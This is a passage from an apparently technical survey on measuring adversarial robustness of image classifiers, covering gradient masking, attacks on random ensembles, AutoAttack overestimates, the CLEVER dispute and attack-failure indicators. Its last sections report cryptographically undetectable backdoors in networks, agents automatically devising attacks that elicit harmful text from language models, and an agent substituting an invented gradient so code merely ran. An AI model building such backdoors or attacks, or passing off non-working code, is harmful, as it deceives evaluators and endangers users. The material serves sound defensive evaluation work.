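Other metrics might detect this masking better. If the gradient changes direction over very short distances, PGD's steps keep changing direction too, and both its collinearity and its cosine with FGSM should be low. The gradient norm might be unusually high, because extreme entries dominate it. Replacing the front end's gradient with random noise, as Räber and colleagues did with Hyperprior, would probably leave accuracy about the same, which would show that the real gradient doesn't help the attack. But nobody appears to have published any of these measurements for such a network.

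### Why query-based attacks fail against the ensemble

Query-based attacks are the usual remedy for masked gradients. One of them, Square Attack, reduced the single network's accuracy to 1% with or without the front end. The ensembles still classified about three quarters of the images correctly under the same attack, even without front ends.

Square Attack works by random search. It proposes a change $u$, queries the network and keeps the change if the loss has risen. Against a random ensemble, the two losses it compares may come from different networks. If network $i$ answered the earlier query and network $j$ answers the new one, the measured improvement is

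$$L_j(x+u)-L_i(x)=\big[L_j(x+u)-L_j(x)\big]+\big[L_j(x)-L_i(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the attacker wants to know. The second is the difference between the two networks on the same image, which is unrelated to $u$. With three networks, this difference disappears only when the same network is used both times, which happens with probability one third. Otherwise, a difference of 0.5 between the networks can easily hide an improvement of 0.02. The attack also compares new losses with the best one so far, so a single high reading from a weak network can make it reject useful changes for a long time.

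Two papers on defences against query-based attacks analyse such errors mathematically. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) considers noise of size $\nu$ added to an input with $d$ values. If $h$ is the true improvement and $L_0$ limits how fast the attacker's objective can change, the probability that the noise reverses the improvement's sign is at most

$$\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}$$

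This limit is loosest for small improvements, but because it is an upper limit, it can't show that errors are common. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) derives a lower limit for a defence that is closer to the ensemble and answers each query with one of two objectives at random. The error probability grows with the angle between the two objectives' gradients, apart from a correction for the step size.

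Randomness alone doesn't protect the ensemble from gradient attacks. PGD reduced the ensemble without front ends to 2% accuracy, apparently because networks with the same architecture share many adversarial examples. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different architectures, PGD left 64% to 67% accuracy, but AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choices, left 29% to 47%. So AutoAttack fails when the ensemble has both defenses, because the front ends stop its gradient attacks and the random choice between networks stops its query-based one.

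The ImageNet results look different because Square Attack reduced a ResNet-18 ensemble without front ends to 2%, but the members of this ensemble were presumably copies of one pretrained network, since its figures are identical to those for a single ResNet-18. With front ends, the ensemble kept 48%.

An attacker can average repeated queries to cancel the randomness, but this uses up the query limit. With 5,000 queries and ten per measurement, Square Attack could test only 500 changes. Query attackers can also adapt to defences that distort the scores they see. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) studies one such defence, AAA-sine. A simple attack reduced its accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% by alternating between lowering and raising the attack's objective.

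Evaluators of a random ensemble also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. An altered image that fools one of the three networks fools the ensemble a third of the time. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if it fools the network in most runs.

### Recent cases where AutoAttack overestimated robustness

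AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly as a safeguard against masked gradients, and researchers still rely on that safeguard. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results because Square Attack doesn't need gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack for a reliable assessment, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

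The argument is reasonable for ordinary networks without randomness, but it isn't a guarantee. In the second table above, the single network whose classifier was trained at 2/255 kept 41.0% accuracy after Square Attack but 15.2% under the transfer attack. AutoAttack has a special version for randomized defences that leaves out Square Attack. The recommendation to use it appears in a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss.

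The clearest recent case is a published defence. "Ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using features from several layers, and combines the layers' scores with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer can dominate and then, for each class, returns the third-highest one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* attacked it in stages, on 100 images per dataset at 8/255:

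| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack overestimated robustness by 50.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 34.1 on CIFAR-100. No stage needed a new technique, but an evaluator had to know about CrossMax to remove it. The defence's gradients also looked meaningful to people. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. This is common in robust networks and had seemed to rule out masking.

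An earlier version of this evaluation made the defence look weaker than it was, because a bug let the attack exceed the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a related failure of its own defence, SAFER, which protects networks that keep adapting while in use. SAFER held up against AutoAttack examples computed on a separate network, keeping about 80% to 84% accuracy under transferred attacks, but it kept only 13% to 18% once an attack took the defence into account. AutoAttack isn't at fault, since it never attacked SAFER directly, but the result shows that withstanding a strong attack computed on another network is little evidence of robustness.

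There may well be other cases. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, notes that some diffusion-based defences returned incorrect gradients until researchers corrected the differentiation. It concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking in every setting.

### The CLEVER dispute

CLEVER is an attempt to measure robustness without running any attack. It estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Let $g(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus that of some other class, and let $L$ be the largest norm of $g$'s gradient within a distance $R$ of the image. A change $\delta$ within that distance can lower $g$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

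$$g(x+\delta)\ge g(x)-L\|\delta\|$$

The other class can't win until $g$ reaches zero, so the image is safe from it up to a distance of

$$\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\,R\right)$$

This would be a guarantee if $L$ were known. CLEVER estimates $L$ by computing gradients at random points near the image and using extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the largest norms. For CIFAR-10, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, used 100 batches of 200 points per image, or 20,000 gradients, whereas comparing FGSM with ten-step PGD takes 11.

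#### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and constructs a network that fools CLEVER:

1. Start with an undefended network, which has adversarial examples close to almost every image.
2. Before the first layer, round every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255, using $h(x)=\lceil 255x\rceil/255$. Ordinary images already use these values, so the network classifies them as before, and adversarial examples stored as ordinary images still work.
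3. The function $h$ is a staircase. It is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump.
4. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and so is its estimate of $L$. CLEVER concludes that the network's output is constant and gives it the highest possible score.

CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a small share $\delta$ of the step. This makes the function continuous and bounds its slope, as the theory requires. A smaller $\delta$ makes it less likely that any sampled point lands on a ramp.

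The ramps have to be extremely narrow, though. Goodfellow's illustration uses $\delta=0.2$. In a CIFAR-10 image, about 614 of the 3,072 pixel values would then lie on a ramp at any random point, and their gradient entries would be five times as large as before. The sum of the absolute values would be roughly the same as without the staircase, so CLEVER's score would hardly change. For 20,000 samples to miss every ramp, $\delta$ would have to be well below $1/(3{,}072\times20{,}000)$, or about $1.6\times10^{-8}$. Such a ramp is less than $10^{-10}$ wide on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. The continuous version defeats CLEVER in theory, but on a computer its ramps would become jumps again.

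Goodfellow's second argument is that no real network strictly meets CLEVER's conditions, because every function that isn't constant changes in jumps on a digital computer. This is usually harmless, but the gradient through a saturated unit can round to zero, and CLEVER does not detect when that happens.

#### How far the reply answers it

Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is for evaluators who know how the network processes its input. Such an evaluator can apply the staircase in the forward direction and ignore it when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. Weng and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network with two such transformations. With the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations no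 longer made the network look more robust.

This resolves the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the staircase and has a good substitute for its gradient. But an adaptive attack requires the same knowledge, so CLEVER loses much of its appeal as an attack-independent measure. Boytsov and colleagues' front end is differentiable, so an evaluator would see no reason to bypass it.

Weng and colleagues also say that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses logits, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region of masked gradients. Using logits helps with saturation at the output but not inside the network. Random sampling helps if the masking is confined to a small region around the image, but not if the function is a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere. Their reply does not answer Goodfellow's first objection, because CLEVER's score is still an estimate.

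CLEVER might still rate the front-end network correctly. If the front end makes gradients larger, CLEVER's estimate of $L$ rises and its score falls, even if those gradients point in the wrong direction. Gradients that are too small make CLEVER overestimate robustness.

### False alarms from curvature

Conversely, a metric can wrongly suggest masking in a robust network. This can happen when the loss is strongly curved but the correct class leads by so much that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

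Weng and colleagues also extend CLEVER with a bound that takes curvature into account, and this bound shows when such a false alarm is possible. Let $\gamma_0$ be the lead of the correct class at the image, $b$ the norm of the lead's gradient there and $a$ the greatest curvature nearby. For changes of limited Euclidean length $\epsilon$, no adversarial example exists if

$$b\epsilon+\tfrac12 a\epsilon^2<\gamma_0$$

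Strong curvature therefore does no harm if the lead is large enough. Take an invented network with two input values, whose lead after a change $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ is

$$m=\gamma_0-\delta_1-5\delta_2^2$$

Here $b=1$ and $a=10$. With a budget of 1, a full step along the gradient lowers the lead by 1. The worst change within that budget lowers the lead by 5.05 and is almost perpendicular to the gradient step (the cosine between them is 0.1).

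| Lead at the image | After the gradient step | After the worst change | Robust? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.95 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | −1.05 | no |

Both versions have a cosine of 0.1 and, measured on the lead, a gain ratio of 0.20. The gradient is an equally poor guide in both, but this makes only the second version look more robust than it is. Changing $\gamma_0$ does not change any gradient, so a metric that uses only gradients of the lead gives both versions the same value. The evaluator also has to check how large the lead is and whether a strong attack can overcome it.

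Measured examples are hard to find. Durgule's network trained at a budget of 0.2 is a candidate, but it could just as well be masked.

### Could a metric withstand deliberate design?

The failures described so far were accidental, except for the staircase. A designer who knows which metric an evaluator will use can add it to the training loss, as Vivek and Babu did with the distance between the logits under single-step and iterative attacks. The score then improves whether or not the network becomes more robust.

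One way to reduce the circularity is to test the attack on a network known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep all of a defended network except its last layer. For each image, they train a new last layer to separate random points well inside the budget from random points at its edge. Each of these edge points is an adversarial example by construction. If the original attack can't find one, it is too weak to support any claim about the defence.

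Eleven of thirteen published evaluations that had overestimated robustness failed this test. In one, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in the attack's code and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack succeeded on all of them, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found the planted examples for only 60% of images. The test would probably also catch Boytsov and colleagues' front end, because the front end stays in place when the last layer changes.

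The test passed two flawed evaluations, one because it attacked the predicted label instead of the true one, and the other because the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. A designer could also exploit the test, because the planted examples lie in random directions and an attack may find them but still miss the ones the designer has hidden.

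Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there may be no complete solution. They consider a dishonest trainer who builds a network in which every input has a nearby adversarial example that the trainer can compute with a secret key. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, they prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. The proofs rely on standard assumptions in cryptography and related fields, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems.

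Suppose that such a backdoor exists for a training method that produces perfectly robust networks. If a metric reliably gave worse scores to the backdoored networks, anyone could use it to tell them from the robust ones, which contradicts the proof. So the metric must give both kinds practically the same scores. This applies to any test that runs in a feasible amount of time, including PGD, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks by someone without the key.

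Nobody has proved this for the deep image classifiers that evaluators usually test. Goldwasser and colleagues have another construction that works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from observers who can't inspect the weights. Someone who can inspect them might recognise the added component, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

An attacker without the key has as much trouble finding the hidden examples as the evaluator does, so the examples may do no harm until the key leaks. In the one-hidden-layer construction, the key could leak quickly, because the trainer adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees one image before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key, then add it to any other image.

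## Carrying out a measurement and reporting it

The steps of a measurement must be done in order, because an early mistake can make every later number meaningless. For example, if the gradients have rounded to zero, an evaluator can't learn anything about the network from a cosine computed with them. The procedure below starts with checks that take almost no computation and ends with adaptive attacks, which take the most work.

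### Preparing the network

The evaluator should first put the network in evaluation mode. In training mode, any dropout layers switch off random neurons, and any batch normalization layers make the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a PyTorch network accidentally left in training mode behaves much like a randomized ensemble. The evaluator can check the mode by classifying the same images twice in differently composed batches. The two sets of logits should agree except for rounding.

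If randomness is part of the defence, it has to stay on, because switching it off would change the network under test. The evaluator averages each gradient over many random draws. *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 draws, but a safer rule is to keep adding them until accuracy under attack stops falling.

The evaluator should use 32-bit arithmetic, because the smallest positive number in 16-bit arithmetic is about $6\times10^{-8}$ and gradients round to zero much sooner. The evaluator should also count the images whose gradient is exactly zero, both at the clean image and during PGD. If there are any, the attack should use the difference between two logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

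### Choosing the attacks, budgets and images

The named attack should be the one used to support the robustness claim, usually PGD with particular settings. The reference attack should be stronger and, if possible, of a different kind, such as AutoAttack together with a transfer attack. It's best to choose both before seeing any results, since a later choice could favour one network. An image should count as robust under the reference only if every attack, including the named one, has failed on it, so that the overestimate can't be negative.

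For a claim about 8/255, sensible budgets would be 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A collapsed network can look much better at one budget than at another, so measuring at only one budget can reverse a comparison.

The number of images determines the sampling error. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images withstands an attack, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

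For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so 200 images are too few to reliably distinguish 50% from 55%.

Both attacks should use the same images. The overestimate $O$ is then the fraction of images on which the named attack fails and the reference succeeds, and its standard error is $\sqrt{O(1-O)/n}$. With 1,000 images, an overestimate of 10 points has a standard error of 0.9 points. If each attack had its own sample of 1,000 images and the accuracies were near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The scores below are ratios of averages, so their error is easiest to estimate by recalculating them on many random resamples of the images.

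Sampling error covers only the choice of images. It doesn't account for adversarial examples that every attack missed or for differences between training runs. A claim about a training method, rather than a single network, requires measuring several networks trained with different random seeds.

### Computing the scores

One score from each family is enough to start with: the gain ratio, the FGSM–PGD cosine and the inverse Slope over a full-budget step. The three can fail in different ways, and the inverse Slope doesn't depend on PGD.

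A convenient loss for the gain ratio and inverse Slope is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive once an attack has made it misclassify. With this loss, neither ratio depends on the scale of the logits.

Interpreting the scores also requires two comparison networks of the same architecture. A robust network, which has remained accurate under strong attacks, shows what a good score looks like, and an undefended network shows how bad a score can be without any defence.

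*Auto-ART* also screens networks before running compute-intensive attacks. It claims that 92% of the configurations its screening flagged did mask their gradients, but it doesn't say how many masked networks the screening missed. The figure comes from a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have checked it independently.

### Running PGD until it stops improving

Next, the evaluator doubles the number of PGD steps, and then the number of restarts, until the average loss stops rising. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes a similar sanity test, which checks that more iterations make an attack more successful. Loss is more informative than accuracy here because it can keep rising on images that the network still classifies correctly.

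The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further a finished attack could go. Let $\delta$ be PGD's final change and $g$ the gradient at the point it has reached:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\delta^\top g$$

This is the additional loss that the gradient predicts from moving to the best point within the budget. It is zero when the gradient offers no further improvement, but also when the gradient itself is zero, which is another reason to count zero gradients first.

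*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracked the FOSC of networks during training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. In an unstable run, FOSC changed sharply within one epoch while validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fluctuated only slightly, so a developer watching only the accuracy could easily have missed the change.

A loss that has stopped rising shows that PGD has converged, but not necessarily near the worst case. If the scores disagree, or if someone will rely on the result, the evaluator still needs an adaptive attack. Plotting the loss surface can help the evaluator design one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted the surface in stages, and it became smoother as sources of roughness were removed, ending with the defence's randomness. Such plots show which parts of a defence the attack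 has to work around.

### Finding out why an attack failed

A bad score suggests a problem but doesn't identify its cause. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, with an indicator to detect each one and a suggested fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use an approximate gradient for the component responsible |
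| 2. Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over the defence's randomness or over random changes to the image |
| 3. Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| 4. Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
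| 5. Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute network used for the attack but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss that the attack optimizes |

Indicators 2 and 4 need thresholds. For indicator 2, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_s$ the losses at $s=100$ random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001. The variability is

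$$V=\min\left\{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right\}$$

For indicator 4, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$. The share of the improvement that came in the last $k$ steps is

$$D=\frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

In the appendix of the preprint *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), $V$ averaged 0.41 and 1.00 for the two defences with unstable losses and at most 0.03 for the other networks, so the 10% threshold separates the two groups by a wide margin. $D$ is less useful for short attacks. With $k=10$, the last ten steps of a ten-step attack are the whole attack, so $D$ equals 1 whenever the loss improves at all.

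To save computation, the evaluator computes indicators 1 and 2 on about ten images and makes any repairs before running the full attack. A random sample of ten images will miss a problem that affects 10% of images about 35% of the time. The evaluator then computes indicators 3 to 5 from the finished run. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator tries indicator 6 on a small sample.

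#### Results on seven defences

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then repaired the attacks. They also ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with each of its two losses, and the last column of the table shows the lower of the two accuracies.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Indicators triggered | Accuracy, repaired attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack's PGD |
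|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1, 6 | 1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 9% | 28% |
| Random transformations of the input | 32% | 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | 48% | 4, 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on how predictions change nearby | 77% | 4, 5, 6 | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that misdirects gradients | 74% | 1, then 5 | 1% | 51% |
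| Detector that rejects unusual inputs | 75% | 4, 6 | 3% | 2% |

Some attacks were simple to repair. The diverse ensemble's designers had used ten PGD steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced its accuracy from 48% to 0%. The attack on the k-winners-take-all network was harder to repair. Pintor and colleagues had to average the loss over 2,000 random points, and two of the indicators still fired, so the resulting accuracy of 9% may be too high.

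When Pintor and colleagues attacked the defence directly, its JPEG compression triggered indicator 1. The original evaluation had avoided this by attacking a network without the compression and transferring the results, but this triggered indicator 5. The repaired attack used approximate gradients for both the compression and the misleading layer.

AutoAttack's PGD matched the repaired attack to within two points on four defences but left 12 to 50 points more accuracy on the other three. Neither of its losses was always better, so an evaluator should run both. Cross-entropy left the distilled network with 99% accuracy, while the ratio of logit differences left it with 0%. On the first of the two detectors, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 3%, while the ratio reduced it only to 68%.

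No indicator fired on an undefended network with 0% accuracy or on an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is reassuring, but two sound evaluations are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms.

Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it, was a common software error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). On the defence with random transformations, the original attack discarded an adversarial example on 33% of the images. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the newer library SecML-Torch, describes an implementation that keeps the best point it finds. Evaluators who use other software should check which point it returns.

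#### What the indicators can miss

Like the finite-difference check, Indicator 2 is limited to a small part of the FGSM step. Its distance of 0.001 is about 1/1,700 of a full step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The three scores complement the indicators because they cover the whole step.

Indicator 6 is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues tested six more recent defences, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But Gomes's unlimited PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% on networks from three of the same papers. The result evidently depends on how the evaluator runs the unlimited attack. A failure is a good reason to try a different loss, but it doesn't show that the measured accuracy at the original budget is too high.

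Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack might still succeed when no indicator fires, because the indicators detect only known failures.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares two hypothetical networks, C and D, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and PGD takes 40 steps with five restarts. The table gives the average losses and the loss increase that the gradient predicts for a full FGSM step.

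| Network | Clean loss | FGSM loss | PGD loss | Predicted gain | Gain ratio | Inverse Slope | Cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust benchmark | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Undefended benchmark | −8.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| C | −3.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| D | −5.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

For D, FGSM raises the loss by 1.5 and PGD raises it by 2.5, so the gain ratio is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The gain predicted from the gradient is 5.0, so the inverse Slope is 1.5/5.0, or 0.30. C's scores are all close to the robust benchmark's, while D's are clearly worse.

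| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | With an adaptive attack added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 58.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| D | 74.0% | 68.0% | 47.0% | 31.0% |

Under PGD, D is 14 points more robust than C. Under AutoAttack, it is 3 points less robust, but that difference is too small to be sure of with 1,000 images. Doubling the number of PGD steps raises D's average loss by only 0.02, so too few steps can't explain why the two attacks disagree. D's poor scores justify an adaptive attack. The evaluator reads D's code, finds a filter in front of the classifier and leaves it out when computing gradients, which reduces D's accuracy to 31%. For a fair comparison, the evaluator puts equal effort into attacking C, which lowers its accuracy by one point.

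The evaluator could report: "At 8/255, 40-step PGD with five restarts overestimates robust accuracy by 5.0 points for C (standard error 0.7) and 37.0 points for D (standard error 1.5), relative to AutoAttack combined with an adaptive attack on each network." The overestimate is 9% of C's accuracy under PGD and 54% of D's. The three scores indicated where to look, but none could have predicted the size of D's overestimate.

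### Interpreting and reporting the scores

Good and bad here mean close to the robust benchmark and well below it.

| Pattern | What one may say |
|---|---|
| Good scores, and the reference attack lowers accuracy little | These attacks found no substantial masking at these budgets |
| Bad scores, with high accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD | The network masks its gradients from FGSM, and the accuracy gap is a minimum for FGSM's overestimate |
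| Bad scores, with low accuracy under both | The network is vulnerable but has little false robustness |
| Bad scores, with high accuracy under PGD | The robustness is in doubt until an adaptive attack has tested it |
| Good gain ratio but low cosine | The attacks may have found different, equally harmful changes, or may both have failed |
| Good scores, but a query-based or transfer attack beats PGD | PGD is unreliable here, so the scores that use it are too |
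| Many zero gradients | Nothing yet, until the evaluator has changed the loss |

A report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement:

- the exact network, its numerical precision and how the evaluator handled any randomness;
- the dataset, the number of images and how the evaluator selected them;
- every budget, including those with unfavourable results;
- both attacks with their losses, step sizes, numbers of steps and restarts, and software versions;
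- the raw losses and accuracies;
- the formula for each score and the benchmark networks' scores;
- the overestimate in points, with its standard error;
- the indicators that fired and the repairs that followed;
- the adaptive attack, or a plain statement that the evaluator didn't try one.

### Whether language models can write the attacks

Metrics that are easy to compute are attractive largely because adaptive attacks require so much expert work. If a language model could write those attacks, evaluators would have less need for such metrics. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published defences and on 24 simplified versions written for a course. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

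The agent, a program that lets a language model write and run code, had to work in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences, it got 31 of the 51 implementations running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11, or about 21% of the 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences but far fewer of the published ones.

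Gradient masking was one of the main obstacles. In one case, the model replaced a component that had no gradient with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient's direction was useless. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

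The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. In a later version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the course defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026, so current success rates may be considerably higher.

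*Claudini* (2026) reports that autonomous agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any evaluation of a defence should at least include this kind of automated search for attacks. The attacks were designed to elicit harmful text, so the result doesn't show that the same agents could get past an image defence that masks its gradients.

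An attempt costs a few dollars, so it makes sense to try an agent on any finished defence with public code. A successful attack is better evidence than a bad score, because anyone can check the adversarial examples. A failed attempt is weak evidence, since even the best combination of agents failed on 63% of the published defences. An attack that succeeds by the benchmark's standard may still be too weak to serve as a reference attack, because halving a defence's accuracy may leave many adversarial examples undiscovered, which would make the measured overestimate too small.

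Metrics that take little compute are still useful when an agent would be too slow, for example when checking a network every few hundred batches during training. They can also help the evaluator interpret an agent's failed attack. If the cosine is far below the robust benchmark's, the evaluator has good reason to keep looking for an attack that works.
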